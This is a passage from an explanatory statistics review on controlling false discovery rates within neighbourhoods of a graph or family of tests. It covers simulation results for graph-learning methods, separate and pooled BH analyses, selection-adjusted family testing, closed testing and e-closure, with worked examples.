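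This accounts for nearly all of GFCSL's local FDR in the dense nonlinear design. The design has about 1,065 real links, based on its average numbers of links per variable. In the linear version with the same number of samples, GFCSL found 87 per cent of the real links within radius 3 of the target. If it does as well here on links that don't involve the target, it makes about 1,000 findings, and the cutoff is 0.1 × 1,000/19,900, or about 0.005. With 199 possible links at the target, we expect one chance finding there, and at least one in about 63 per cent of trials if the tests are independent. Since 179 of those 199 links are false, the average FDP should be about 0.63 × 0.9, or 0.57, which is close to the 0.54 that Melikechi and colleagues observed.

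The calculation assumes that GFCSL controls the global FDR correctly, so we should expect a large local error in this design even when the global guarantee holds.

The average of 0.54 also understates how misleading the findings were, because a trial with no findings around the target counts as an FDP of zero. If about 90 per cent of the reported links to the target were false, then GFCSL reported links to the target in only about 60 of the 100 trials, and the zeros from the other 40 or so lowered the average.

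In the sparse nonlinear design, trials that report no links count as zero error and lower the average even more. BNWSL has a local FDR of 0.04, well below the target of 0.1, but it found almost none of the real links. It must have reported links in only about four trials, and nearly all of those links were false. GFCL and GFCSL have higher rates, 0.23 and 0.17, and also found almost no real links at radius 1. The rates are lower than in the dense nonlinear design because this graph has only about 207 real links, which keeps the cutoff stricter.

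In the dense nonlinear design, GFCSL's local FDR falls from 0.54 at radius 1 to 0.46 at radius 2 and 0.07 at radius 3. A larger neighbourhood includes many links between other variables, where linear tests work. The radius 3 figure understates the error rate for graphs that include a link to the target, because trials without one have no neighbourhood and count as zero. Averaged over only the 60 or so trials with a neighbourhood, the rate would be about 0.12, close to the global target.

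### When the tests work around the target

In the dense linear design with 500 samples, the tests have enough data to detect the target's links. The local FDRs of the five global methods ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 at radius 1, from 0.03 to 0.15 at radius 2 and from 0.02 to 0.10 at radius 3. The global guarantee was therefore a fair guide to the error in this neighbourhood, though it overstated the error at radius 1.

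The design explains this too. The target has real links to 10 per cent of the other variables, while only about 5 per cent of all pairs are really linked. At a cutoff of 0.005 we expect 0.9 false links to the target, and GFCSL found about 16 of the 20 real ones. About 5 per cent of the links it reports to the target should therefore be false, compared with the 6 per cent that Melikechi and colleagues observed.

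With 100 samples instead of 500, GFCSL's local FDR rose to 0.13 at radius 1 and 0.22 at radius 2. It found only 16 per cent of the target's links, so a few false links made up a larger share of those it reported.

### Local gap or failed global control?

GFCL's results in the sparse linear design need a different explanation. Its local FDR was 0.38 at radius 1, 0.40 at radius 2 and 0.36 at radius 3, while DSNWSL's stayed at or below 0.01. The target is linked to 2 per cent of the other variables, while about 1 per cent of all pairs are linked, and GFCL found 92 per cent of the target's links.

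Even if GFCL had found every real link in the graph, its cutoff should have let through only about 0.24 false links to the target per trial. A false share of 0.38 implies more than two per trial, roughly nine times as many. True nulls around the target must have passed far more often than the cutoff allows, so the p-values there were invalid. This is probably because, with only 100 samples, the lasso fails to remove all the indirect correlation between the target and variables two or three steps away. GFCSL tested the same pairs at the same target FDR with a different regression, and its local FDR at radius 1 was 0.09, which supports this explanation.

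If so many tests were invalid, the global FDR may also have exceeded 0.1. Melikechi and colleagues don't report error rates for the whole graph, so we can't check this from their tables, but one of their figures makes it likely. At radius 4, GFCL's local FDR was still 0.29. For the whole list to stay at 10 per cent false, a neighbourhood with 29 per cent false links can hold at most about a third of all findings. Going by the design's average numbers of links, radius 4 takes in more than half of the real links. So at least part of GFCL's excess was probably a failure of global control, which a local guarantee based on the same p-values would not have prevented.

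Other tests of the procedure have been more favourable. Liu also simulated 200 variables with 100 samples, and the lasso version had a global FDR between 0.08 and 0.10 at a target of 0.1. But the graphs had a different structure, and Liu's theorem guarantees control only in the limit, as the numbers of samples and variables grow. *GGM knockoff filter* (Li and Maathuis, 2019) independently tested both versions on 200 variables with between 1,500 and 4,000 samples. Both controlled the global FDR in most settings, but failed to control it in one type of graph when its links were weak.

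The five designs therefore contain at least two kinds of local error. The dense nonlinear results show a true gap, in which global error is correctly controlled but most findings at the target are false. GFCL's errors in the sparse linear design come mainly from invalid tests. An analyst looking only at the list of findings would have trouble telling the two kinds of error apart.

### Pathwise selection on the same data

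A method can achieve a low local FDR by reporting no links, so the share of real links it detects matters as much. The next table gives that share for three of the methods at radius 1 and radius 3.

| Design | Pathwise selection | GFCSL | DSNWSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear, 100 samples | 0.85, 0.31 | 0.60, 0.29 | 0.60, 0.28 |
| Sparse nonlinear, 100 samples | 0.83, 0.30 | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.00 |
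| Dense linear, 100 samples | 0.43, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.02 | 0.07, 0.00 |
| Dense linear, 500 samples | 0.87, 0.51 | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.75, 0.72 |
| Dense nonlinear, 500 samples | 0.76, 0.39 | 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00, 0.05 |

Pathwise selection found far more of the target's links than the global methods in the nonlinear designs, and its local FDR at radius 1 stayed between 0.11 and 0.19 in all five. The results aren't directly comparable, because Melikechi and colleagues let pathwise selection accept q-values of up to 0.2 at the target but ran the global methods at 0.1. At larger radii, the local FDR of pathwise selection sometimes passed 0.2, peaking at 0.24 at radius 2 in the dense nonlinear design.

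In the linear designs, other methods found more links than pathwise selection at a similar local FDR. With 500 samples in the dense linear design, GFCSL found 87 per cent of the links within radius 3 with a local FDR of 0.10, while pathwise selection found 51 per cent with a local FDR of 0.09. In the sparse linear design, an older algorithm called hybrid parents and children, which offers no FDR guarantee, found 54 per cent of the links within radius 3 and pathwise selection found 31 per cent, both with a local FDR of 0.07.

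Much of pathwise selection's advantage in the nonlinear designs comes from how it tests for links. It repeatedly fits gradient-boosted decision trees, which can detect curved relationships, to random halves of the data. When Melikechi and colleagues ran the pathwise scheme with BH and linear p-values instead, it found practically none of the target's links in the dense nonlinear design, just like the global methods.

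In the sparse linear design, the BH version had a local FDR of 0.96 at radius 1. There were fewer samples than variables, so Melikechi and colleagues computed its p-values from pairwise associations, without adjusting for the other variables. Many variables correlate with the target without having a direct link to it, and the procedure counted them as neighbours. Working outwards from a target therefore doesn't protect against errors from a test that detects association rather than direct links.

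### Breast-cancer data

Melikechi and colleagues also analysed data on 547 breast-cancer patients, with 10,744 variables covering genes, proteins, small RNA molecules and three clinical targets: tumour type, stage and survival. They ran GFCSL at several target FDRs and reported 0.1, the lowest at which it linked stage to survival, a connection with strong clinical support. The resulting graph was readable at radius 1 and extremely dense at radius 2.

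A similar expansion occurred in their data on the brains and cognitive abilities of 1,188 people. Starting from a test of fluid cognition and following the links through one brain region, GFCSL reached 18 of the 213 variables within two steps and 148 within three. Pathwise selection reached 7 within two steps and 23 within three.

A dense graph could be correct, since thousands of genes may really depend on one another. For outside evidence, Melikechi and colleagues compared the links between proteins in each breast-cancer graph with STRING, a database of protein interactions. They counted a link as supported if the pair had at least moderate confidence in STRING, and estimated how many supported links to expect by chance by drawing random pairs from the measured proteins 100,000 times.

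| Method | Protein links | Supported by STRING | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFCSL | 112 | 15 | 22.4 |
| Pathwise selection | 34 | 22 | 6.8 |

About a fifth of random pairs have support in STRING, compared with 13 per cent of GFCSL's links and 65 per cent of those from pathwise selection. GFCSL still did no better than chance after a transformation that makes each variable closer to normal. STRING supported 66 of its 388 links, and chance would give 77.8.

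These shares are not error rates, because two proteins can depend on each other in tumours without a recorded interaction, and proteins with a recorded interaction may not be directly linked in a conditional independence graph. Even so, if most of GFCSL's 112 links were real, we would expect them to appear in the database more often than random pairs do.

We can't tell from the data whether GFCSL's global FDR was actually near 0.1, so this may not be a gap between global and local error. The method assumes normally distributed data, but tumour type, stage and survival are categories. It also produced an implausible graph when Li and Maathuis applied it to 50 genes at a target of 0.2, linking all 1,225 possible pairs, while BH linked 513.

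## How can errors be controlled in a neighbourhood named in advance?

An analyst who knows before the study which variable matters can treat the tests around it as a separate family and run BH on them alone. If those tests are independent or positively dependent, the FDR in the neighbourhood stays at or below the target, whatever the rest of the study contains.

### The price of a separate analysis

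In the earlier example, 200 of the 2,000 tests were on the variable of interest, and only two of those 200 involved real effects. The pooled analysis had a cutoff of 0.0175. Applying BH at 0.1 to the 200 tests alone gives a cutoff of 0.0005 if it makes one finding and 0.001 if it makes two. The expected number of false findings drops from 3.5 to about 0.2, and the local FDR from 0.64 to 0.099.

The separate analysis also loses real effects. If the tests are one-sided and normally distributed, an effect that the pooled analysis detects 80 per cent of the time has z-values centred on about 2.95. The separate analysis detects it only about 42 per cent of the time. About a third of such studies would report nothing on the variable, and their FDP counts as zero in the FDR. The average FDP in the other two-thirds is about 0.15.

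The next table makes the same comparison for neighbourhoods with more real effects, using expected counts and letting the power change with the cutoff.

| Real effects among the 200 tests | Cutoff, pooled | Cutoff, separate | True findings, pooled | True findings, separate | False findings, pooled | False findings, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0175 | 0.001 (two findings) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
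| 20 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 16 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 32 | 32 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 83 | 90 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The two analyses agree when the neighbourhood has the same proportion of real effects as the other tests, which here is about 44 in 200. Analysing the neighbourhood separately reduces power if it has fewer real effects than that and increases power if it has more. With 100 real effects, the separate analysis finds about seven more of them, and still only 5 per cent of its findings are false.

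### Do separate guarantees add up?

Splitting a Bonferroni analysis into two halves, each at 0.05, roughly doubles the overall chance of a false finding. Efron argues that false discovery rates mostly avoid this problem because they are proportions. Suppose each of two classes has its own cutoff, chosen so that a case that passes it has a 10 per cent chance of being null. The combined rate is a weighted average of the two rates, so it is also 10 per cent, whatever share of the findings comes from each class. But a combined rate of 10 per cent does not guarantee 10 per cent in each class, as the 2,000 tests showed, because it fixes only the average.

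This argument concerns probabilities for a randomly drawn case. The FDR is the expected value of a proportion, which is harder to combine across classes. Efron gives an approximate argument that the combined FDR also stays within the target when each class has a reasonable number of expected findings, and his simulations of BH were consistent with this. He has no exact proof, and he notes that the result fails when those numbers are very small.

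Running BH at 0.1 separately in each class can push the combined FDR above 0.1. If there are two independent classes and every null is true, each class has a false finding in 10 per cent of studies, and at least one of the two has one in 19 per cent. Every finding is false in this case, so the combined FDR is 0.19. With ten such classes it is 0.65. In the 2,000-test example, the combined share of false findings stays near 8 per cent even when the analyst tests the neighbourhood separately, because there are hundreds of true findings elsewhere.

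The problem also affects methods that don't use p-values. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that keeps its correlations with the other variables but adds no information about the outcome. The knockoff filter scores each variable and its copy for importance. A null variable is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of losses estimates the number of false wins. The filter uses the most lenient cutoff at which

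(1 + losses) / wins ≤ target FDR.

*Group Competition Test* (Deng and Fu, 2025) proves that running such a filter separately on two independent groups can push the combined FDR above the target. When the groups are similar, the paper's procedure corrects this with a penalty that grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

The ratio also can't meet a target of 0.1 with fewer than ten wins, which is a problem in small neighbourhoods. A separate knockoff analysis of a neighbourhood with two real effects would almost always report nothing, whereas BH would still find some of them.

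### Neighbourhoods too small to analyse alone

BH is valid on a small family of tests, but it is difficult to estimate a local fdr or a null distribution from so few. Efron calculates that an estimated false discovery rate at a given cutoff has a relative error of about 30 per cent when ten findings are expected. If 1 per cent of z-values pass the cutoff, an expected count of ten requires about 1,000 tests.

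Efron's slice of 82 brain locations, at distance 18 from the back of the brain, is far below that size. His solution borrows the estimate from the whole brain and corrects it in three steps:

1. Estimate the combined local fdr at each z-value from all 15,443 locations.
2. Fit a logistic regression, which here gives a smooth estimate of the slice's share of the locations at each z-value.
3. Divide the slice's overall share, 82/15,443 or 0.0053, by its share at that z-value, and multiply the combined local fdr by the result.

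For instance, if the slice made up 2 per cent of the locations at some high z-value, nearly four times its overall share, a combined local fdr of 0.4 would fall to about 0.11 for the slice.

This is Efron's relation between separate and combined rates with one substitution. The exact formula uses the slice's share of the null locations at each z-value. Nobody can observe that share, so Efron uses the slice's share of all locations instead. This assumes that the slice has the same proportion of true nulls as the rest of the brain and that its null z-values follow the same distribution. An error in the first assumption is usually harmless, because a class that interests researchers probably contains more real effects than average, and the method then overstates the local fdr. If half the cases in a small class are real effects and almost none elsewhere are, the method overstates the class's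 local fdr about twofold.

The shared null distribution is the riskier assumption. Almost all cases with z-values near zero are null, so if the assumption holds, the slice's share of cases should be flat there, and Efron found that it was. But this check covers the middle of the distribution, and the method is used on the tails. In one band of the same scans, all the z-values were shifted upward, and the method would count that shift as evidence of real effects.

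Borrowing makes the estimate much more precise. In the earlier simulation with 50 of 5,000 tests in the small class, the standard deviation of the log of the class's estimated local fdr was only 1.61 times that of the combined estimate. Efron would have expected a ratio of 10 from a direct estimate, based on sample size alone. The borrowed figure is still an estimate and doesn't come with a bound on the local FDR.

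Efron also extends the method to neighbourhoods without a sharp edge. The estimate can weight each location by its distance from the target, for example by 1/(1 + distance/10), so that a location ten units away counts half as much as one at the target.

### Reporting only the neighbourhoods with findings

Many studies test dozens of neighbourhoods separately and then describe only the promising ones. Each analysis may be valid, but the selection favours neighbourhoods where chance produced low p-values.

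In *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, Benjamini and Bogomolov calculate how much selecting families can inflate the error rate within them. In one example, there are 100 families of two hypotheses each, all true nulls. The analyst selects every family with at least one p-value below 0.05, then applies Bonferroni at 0.05 within each, which means a cutoff of 0.025 per hypothesis. About ten families are selected, and about five of those contain a false finding. The error rate among the selected families is 0.51, about ten times the nominal level. With 20 families of 100 true nulls each, the same rule selects nearly every family and the rate is 0.049, so the inflation depends on the share of families that the selection excludes.

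Since no method can protect each selected family under every selection rule, Benjamini and Bogomolov aim to control the average error over the selected families. Their correction multiplies the testing level by the share of families selected. If the analyst selects R of m families and wants an average FDR of q, the level within each selected family is

q × R/m.

In the example, selecting ten of the 100 families lowers the level from 0.05 to 0.005 and the Bonferroni cutoff to 0.0025. An average of about 0.5 families per study then contain a false finding, which is 5 per cent of the ten selected.

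The proof uses the same arithmetic. When k families are selected, each has an expected FDP of at most qk/m and a weight of 1/k in the average, so it contributes at most q/m. The total over all m families is therefore at most q. This argument requires the families to be independent. It also requires that changing the p-values in a selected family doesn't change how many families are selected, as long as that family stays selected. Selecting families by running BH on one p-value per family meets the second requirement. Benjamini and Bogomolov also prove the result for positively dependent p-values when BH or Bonferroni is used within families and the selection rule meets a mild condition.

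The correction can make real effects much harder to detect. Suppose the 200 tests on the variable of interest form one of ten neighbourhoods, and the analyst selects three. The level falls from 0.1 to 0.03, and the cutoff for two findings falls from 0.001 to 0.0003. BH then detects each of the two real effects about 28 per cent of the time, down from 42 per cent. An analyst who names a single neighbourhood in advance and reports on it whatever the outcome doesn't need this correction.

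An average over neighbourhoods can also hide a high proportion of false findings in one of them, just as the global FDR can. Benjamini and Bogomolov describe 40 selected families, of which 36 have one true finding each and four have ten findings each, half of them false. The average FDP is 0.05, but the FDP in each of those four families is 0.5, and 26 per cent of all the findings are false. The average FDP can also be higher than the proportion of false findings in the whole list. If 20 families have one true and one false finding each, and another 20 have 18 true findings each, the average FDP is 0.25, but only 5 per cent of all the findings are false.

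A much stricter option is to test every family at q/m, which is 0.01 for ten neighbourhoods and a target of 0.1. The highest FDP among the families can't exceed the sum of their FDPs, so its expected value is at most q.

Analysts must also decide what counts as a family. Benjamini and Bogomolov discuss a study by Stein and colleagues that tested 448,293 genetic variants against brain volume at 31,622 locations, about 14 billion hypotheses. Stein and colleagues first corrected for multiple testing by location, keeping the best variant at each, but then mapped the brain regions linked to five variants. Benjamini and Bogomolov argue that each variant should have been a family, because the study's conclusions were about variants.

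### Several groupings at once

A study may need to control the FDR for more than one list, such as a list of variants and a list of the genes that contain them. Controlling it for the first doesn't necessarily control it for the second. Katsevich and Sabatti (2017), in *Multilayer Knockoff Filter*, simulated 500 variables in 50 groups of ten, with 70 real effects spread over ten groups. At a target FDR of 0.2, the ordinary knockoff filter had an FDP of 0.21 for variables but 0.58 for groups. The true findings were concentrated in a few groups, while the false ones were scattered over many groups with no real effects.

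*The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2015) handles this problem with p-values. It gives each group a Simes p-value, the smallest value of (number of tests × p-value ÷ rank) in the group. For the ten p-values in the first table of this reference, that is 0.010, the lowest figure in the last column. A hypothesis becomes a finding only if its own p-value is at or below one cutoff and its group's Simes p-value is at or below another. The procedure uses the most lenient pair of cutoffs that keeps the estimated FDP within its target for both hypotheses and groups.

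The p-filter works with any number of groupings, which need not be nested. Barber and Ramdas applied it to brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, testing whether activity at 41,073 locations was related to the meaning of the text read four, six or eight seconds earlier. They set one FDR target for individual tests, another for locations with all three delays grouped together, and a third for groups containing all the tests in one of 90 brain regions at one delay.

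For independent or positively dependent p-values, the p-filter controls the FDR of the individual findings and the FDR of the groups in every grouping. A group counts as false only if it contains a finding and all its nulls are true, so a group with one real effect doesn't count as false, even if it has nine false findings. The neighbourhood of 200 tests could pass the group filter because of its two real effects and keep its three or four false findings. Barber and Ramdas say that their method, unlike Benjamini and Bogomolov's, doesn't control the average FDR within groups.

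Katsevich and Sabatti's multilayer knockoff filter gives the same kind of guarantee without p-values. In their example it reduced the FDP from 0.21 to 0.05 for variables and from 0.58 to 0.17 for groups. The proven bound is looser, at 1.93 times the target for each grouping, or 0.386 for a target of 0.2. Making the filter stricter by the same factor lowers the bound to the target, but Katsevich and Sabatti recommend against this because the uncorrected filter met its targets in all their simulations.

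These methods are narrower than local control because they only assess whether a reported neighbourhood contains any real effects. They are useful when the main concern is reporting neighbourhoods that contain none, but they don't bound the share of false findings inside a neighbourhood.

### Regions of input space

A neighbourhood can also be a region of input space, such as all the people who carry a particular genetic variant. A second variant might affect the risk of a disease only in those people.

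In *Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees*, Gimenez and Zou (2019) call a feature a local null at a point if it carries no information about the outcome when the other features are fixed at their values there. A feature is null in a region if it is null at every point in it. Their local FDR is the expected share of the features selected for a region that are null in it. The definition lets the feature itself vary, so it doesn't cover the earlier loan model, in which age matters only below 25. Age would count as relevant to older applicants too, since changing it to 24 could change their price.

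Gimenez and Zou build the knockoffs from the full data set rather than only the data inside each region. Valid knockoffs require a good model of how the features are distributed, and restricting the data changes that distribution while leaving less data to estimate it. For each region, they then keep the cases in which both the original features and their knockoffs fall inside, score the features on those cases, and apply the knockoff filter's usual cutoff. If only the originals had to fall inside, they would differ systematically from their knockoffs, and a knockoff would no longer be a fair comparison for a null feature.

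This procedure provably controls the local FDR in each of several non-overlapping regions. It was also tested in simulations with 200 genetic variants, two of which acted as switches that determined which other variants affected the outcome. With a target of 0.2 and between 5,000 and 50,000 cases, the procedure controlled the local FDR in all four regions defined by the switches. The global filter controlled the global FDR, but many of the features it selected were irrelevant in a given region.

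The local procedure had less power when a region contained few cases. It also has the knockoff filter's minimum list length, so at a target of 0.2 it must select either no features in a region or at least five.

Gimenez and Zou gave the procedure the correct regions in these simulations. For real data, they suggest searching for the split that most changes the features' importance scores, and state that the guarantee still holds. This is doubtful if the search uses the same outcomes as the test, because their theorem assumes the regions are fixed in advance, whereas the search tends to pick regions where some features look important by chance. Using one part of the data to choose the regions and another to test the features would avoid the problem. The guarantee applies to each region separately, so reporting only the regions with findings brings back the selection bias that Benjamini and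 Bogomolov describe.

### Separate or pooled?

Efron presents the choice between pooling and separating classes as a trade-off between variance and bias. Pooling gives a more precise estimate of the false discovery rate, but the pooled rate may be wrong for the class of interest. He leans towards separating classes that differ, and recommends plotting the test statistics against anything that might matter, such as position in the brain or the order in which a machine read the samples. Benjamini and Bogomolov also favour separate families when readers will interpret the results family by family.

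Katsevich and Sabatti instead treat all the variants as one family and all the genes as another, because geneticists usually publish their findings as a list of variants and a list of genes. In Deng and Fu's simulations, grouped tests had more power when the groups differed, but pooled testing could have more power when the groups were alike.

Other researchers reject the choice between pooled and separate analyses. In *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, Cai and Sun show that an ideal procedure that uses the grouping misses fewer real effects than either at the same overall FDR. However, it controls only the overall rate, so it doesn't guarantee error control within any one group. *Local False Discovery Rate Based Methods for Multiple Testing of One-Way Classified Hypotheses* (2017) describes a 2016 method that controls errors both within each group and across all of them, but only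 in an idealised form.

The strongest case for pooling depends on the neighbourhood resembling the rest of the study, which an analyst with 200 tests can rarely verify. If the study will make a claim about one variable, a separate BH analysis is safer, even when it halves the chance of detecting a real effect. The analyst can still publish the pooled list beside it, as long as they claim the local guarantee only for findings that passed the separate analysis.

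## What can be guaranteed for a neighbourhood chosen after seeing the results?

An analyst who names a variable in advance can analyse its neighbourhood separately. Many analysts instead read the whole list of findings and then pick the group that looks most interesting. *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control* (2019) warns that choosing a group this way invalidates the standard guarantees, as does comparing several methods and keeping the preferred result.

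### Choosing from a finished list

An FDR guarantee covers the list that a fixed rule produces. An analyst who keeps only one cluster from that list is using a different rule, and the proof for BH doesn't cover it. The chosen cluster may also contain a higher proportion of errors, because readers tend to notice surprising findings, which are more likely to be false than findings that match what researchers already know.

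*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) describes two common cases in which researchers focus on part of a list of findings. Geneticists often discard findings with small estimated effects, which can break FDR control for the ones they keep. Brain researchers get one list of significant locations but interpret it cluster by cluster. Even keeping only the few smallest p-values from a BH list breaks the guarantee if the analyst decides how many to keep after seeing the data.

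No procedure can control the FDR for every subset of its list without becoming much stricter. A subset made up of one false finding has an FDP of 1, so the highest FDP among all subsets is 1 if the list contains any false finding and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this maximum is the family-wise error rate. In the earlier example with 2,000 tests, BH makes about 28 false findings per study, so this rate is almost 1.

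A method that lets the analyst choose a subset after seeing the results must either give each subset its own error bound or restrict which subsets the analyst may choose. Closed testing gives each subset its own bound.

### Closed testing on four p-values

Goeman and Solari (2012), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, proposed reversing the usual roles. The analyst chooses any set of hypotheses, and the procedure returns a bound on the number of false findings in it. The procedure is closed testing, which statisticians had long used to control the family-wise error rate. It works with intersection hypotheses, each of which states that all the nulls in some set are true. For 95 per cent confidence, the steps are:

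1. Test every intersection hypothesis at a level of 0.05.
2. Reject an intersection only if the tests reject both it and every larger intersection that contains it. Otherwise it survives.
3. In the subset of interest, find the largest surviving set. The subset contains at most that many true nulls, and the rest of its hypotheses are real effects.

Four hypotheses might have p-values of 0.005 (A), 0.01 (B), 0.03 (C) and 0.6 (D). BH at level 0.1 compares these with thresholds of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 respectively, so A, B and C are findings.

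Closed testing needs a test for each of the 15 intersections. The Simes test is a common choice, and it uses the same p-value that the p-filter gives to a group. For C and D together, the Simes p-value is the smaller of 2 × 0.03 ÷ 1 = 0.06 and 2 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.6, which is 0.06.

| Size of set | Simes p-values |
|---|---|
| One | A 0.005, B 0.01, C 0.03, D 0.6 |
| Two | AB 0.01, AC 0.01, AD 0.01, BC 0.02, BD 0.02, CD 0.06 |
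| Three | ABC 0.015, ABD 0.015, ACD 0.015, BCD 0.03 |
| Four | ABCD 0.02 |

Only D and CD have p-values above 0.05. Every set that contains A or B has a p-value below 0.05, so closed testing rejects both A and B. It doesn't reject C, even though C's own p-value is 0.03, because CD contains C.

Closed testing rejects every set within AB, so it guarantees that both A and B are real effects. It guarantees nothing about C alone. The largest set within ABC that it does not reject is C, so at least two of the three are real.

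BH at 0.1 keeps the average FDP of its lists, over repeated studies, at or below 0.1. Closed testing gives a bound for every subset, and in at least 95 per cent of studies all of these bounds are correct.

Closed testing and BH also differ in level, which accounts for part of the gap. At 90 per cent confidence, closed testing would reject CD and guarantee that A, B and C are all real. If we lower the BH target to 0.05, BH still finds all three, because 0.03 is below its third threshold of 0.0375.

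### Why the bounds hold for every subset

Let T be the set of all true nulls in the study. Its intersection hypothesis is true, so the test rejects it in at most 5 per cent of studies. In the other studies T survives, and so every set inside T survives too. The true nulls in any subset of the hypotheses form one of these surviving sets, so their number is at most the size of the largest surviving set within that subset.

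The bounds can therefore fail only when the test wrongly rejects T. The analyst can look at any number of subsets, for any reason, without further correction. Westfall (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, describes the statements about subsets as "free of charge" for anyone who already uses closed testing.

Closed testing can also show that a group contains real effects without showing which they are. Suppose four p-values are 0.028, 0.03, 0.032 and 0.6. At 95 per cent confidence, closed testing doesn't reject any of the four hypotheses individually, because it can't reject the pair that each of the first three forms with the fourth. But it rejects every pair among the first three, so at least two of those three effects are real. Such results are rare in small families of hypotheses and very common in large ones, according to *Simultaneous Control of All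 False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Goeman, Meijer and colleagues, 2017). They suit claims about neighbourhoods, because an analyst may want to say that something near a variable matters before knowing exactly what.

Testing every intersection directly is impossible in a large study. With 2,000 hypotheses, the number of intersections has 603 digits. Goeman and colleagues found an exact shortcut for Simes tests. Let h be the size of the largest surviving set in the whole family, and let α be 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. The guaranteed number of real effects in a subset is the largest value of

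1 − u + (number of p-values in the subset at or below uα/h),

where u runs from 1 to the size of the subset. In the first example h is 2, because CD is the largest survivor. For ABC, setting u to 1 gives a cutoff of 0.025, which two p-values meet, so the value is 2. Setting u to 2 gives a cutoff of 0.05, which all three meet, but the formula then subtracts one, so the value is again 2.

An analyst needs to compute h only once, which takes about as long as sorting the p-values. Evaluating each subset then takes time proportional to its size, so the analyst can explore thousands of neighbourhoods.

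### How much does closed testing guarantee?

The bounds are often far from the true error rate. In the earlier study of 2,000 tests, BH at 0.1 gives about 350 findings, of which 8 per cent are false. If we use expected counts and one-sided normal tests, h is about 1,855 at 95 per cent confidence. Closed testing then guarantees about 145 real effects among the 350 findings, so its upper limit on their FDP is 59 per cent.

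The limit is much lower if the analyst accepts less confidence. Goeman and Solari suggested using the bound at 50 per cent confidence as an estimate of the FDP. In at least half of all studies, it doesn't underestimate the FDP of any subset. In this example it guarantees about 292 real effects, for an estimated FDP of 17 per cent.

The guarantees are weakest for small neighbourhoods, such as the one around the variable of interest, which had 200 tests and only two real effects. At 95 per cent confidence, a single hypothesis needs a p-value of at most 0.000027 (0.05/1,855), which is almost as strict as Bonferroni. Closed testing would guarantee at least one real effect around the variable in only about a quarter of studies, whereas a separate BH analysis, planned in advance, reports something in about two-thirds.

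If 100 of the 200 tests concerned real effects, closed testing would guarantee about 22 of them, while pooled BH would find about 83. Goeman and colleagues proved that the bound approaches the true FDP as the sample and the family both grow, but only for subsets that keep a fixed share of the family. The result doesn't apply to a neighbourhood of a few dozen hypotheses in a very large study.

The number of real effects guaranteed in a subset can't exceed the number of findings there when BH is run on the whole family at the same α. So if a neighbourhood has no BH findings at 0.05, no real effects are guaranteed there at 95 per cent confidence.

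Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019), in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions*, proved that every method for bounding the FDP with a given confidence either is a closed testing procedure or can be improved by one, so a different method could not entirely avoid these limits. They also describe how a bound on a whole list implies bounds on its parts. Suppose we have 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 of 100 findings are real. A neighbourhood containing 15 of those findings then has at least five real ones, because at most 85 real findings can lie outside it. This is the earlier upper limit on a local FDP, with a known bound replacing the list's unknown FDP.

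Simes tests need roughly the same positive dependence as BH, and they can be too conservative when the p-values are positively correlated. *Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (Hemerik, Solari and Goeman, 2018) uses shuffled data instead. For example, an analyst comparing patients with healthy people can shuffle the group labels many times and count how many p-values fall below each cutoff each time. A curve that stays above the counts in 95 per cent of the shuffles limits the number of false findings at every cutoff at once.

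This accounts for the correlations in the data and lets the analyst choose the cutoff after seeing the results. Full closed testing could tighten the bounds, but Hemerik and colleagues say it is usually infeasible with permutations for 20 or more hypotheses. They offer a faster iterative method and an approximation to that method.

### Permitted lists

Closed testing bounds the FDP with a stated confidence. Xu and colleagues showed how to control the FDP's expected value, the FDR, while leaving the analyst some choice. Their e-closure principle uses e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value under the null is at most 1. Under the null, an e-value has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching 20, because otherwise its expected value would exceed 1.

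The method needs an e-value for every set S of hypotheses, written e_S, which measures the evidence against all the nulls in S being true. For a list of findings R, let FDP_S(R) be the share of the list that lies in S. This would be the list's FDP if S were exactly the set of true nulls. The list is permitted at a target of q if

e_S ≥ FDP_S(R)/q for every set S.

One of these sets is the actual set of true nulls, T. Every permitted list, including the one with the highest FDP, therefore has an FDP of at most q × e_T. Since the expected value of e_T is at most 1, the expected value of the highest FDP is at most q. The analyst can therefore study all the data and choose any permitted list without breaking the guarantee.

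Xu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any procedure controlling the FDR can be written in this form with suitable e-values.

We can use the same four p-values as an example, this time with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY), which is BH with the strict correction for arbitrary dependence. To build e_S, Xu and colleagues compare each p-value in S with the BY thresholds for a family the size of S. A p-value that first meets the threshold at rank r contributes 1/(qr), and one that meets no threshold contributes nothing.

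With a target of 0.05, the BY thresholds for two tests are 0.0167 and 0.0333. In the set CD, the p-value of 0.03 first meets the threshold at rank 2 and contributes 1/(0.05 × 2), or 10. The p-value of 0.6 contributes nothing, so the e-value for CD is 10. If C and D were the true nulls, a list with C alone would have an FDP of 1. That list requires an e-value of 1/0.05, or 20, so it isn't permitted. The list AC would have an FDP of 0.5, so it requires an e-value of 10 and passes.

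Checking all 15 sets leaves three non-empty lists that are permitted: A, AB and AC. Ordinary BY selects AB. An analyst who finds C more interesting than B, perhaps because its effect is larger, may report AC instead.

The guarantee covers the pair AC but not C by itself. If C is the only finding in a neighbourhood, the analyst can include it in a permitted list but can't claim that the FDR in that neighbourhood is at most 0.05. A neighbourhood has that guarantee only if its findings form a permitted list on their own.

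### Which methods allow a choice?

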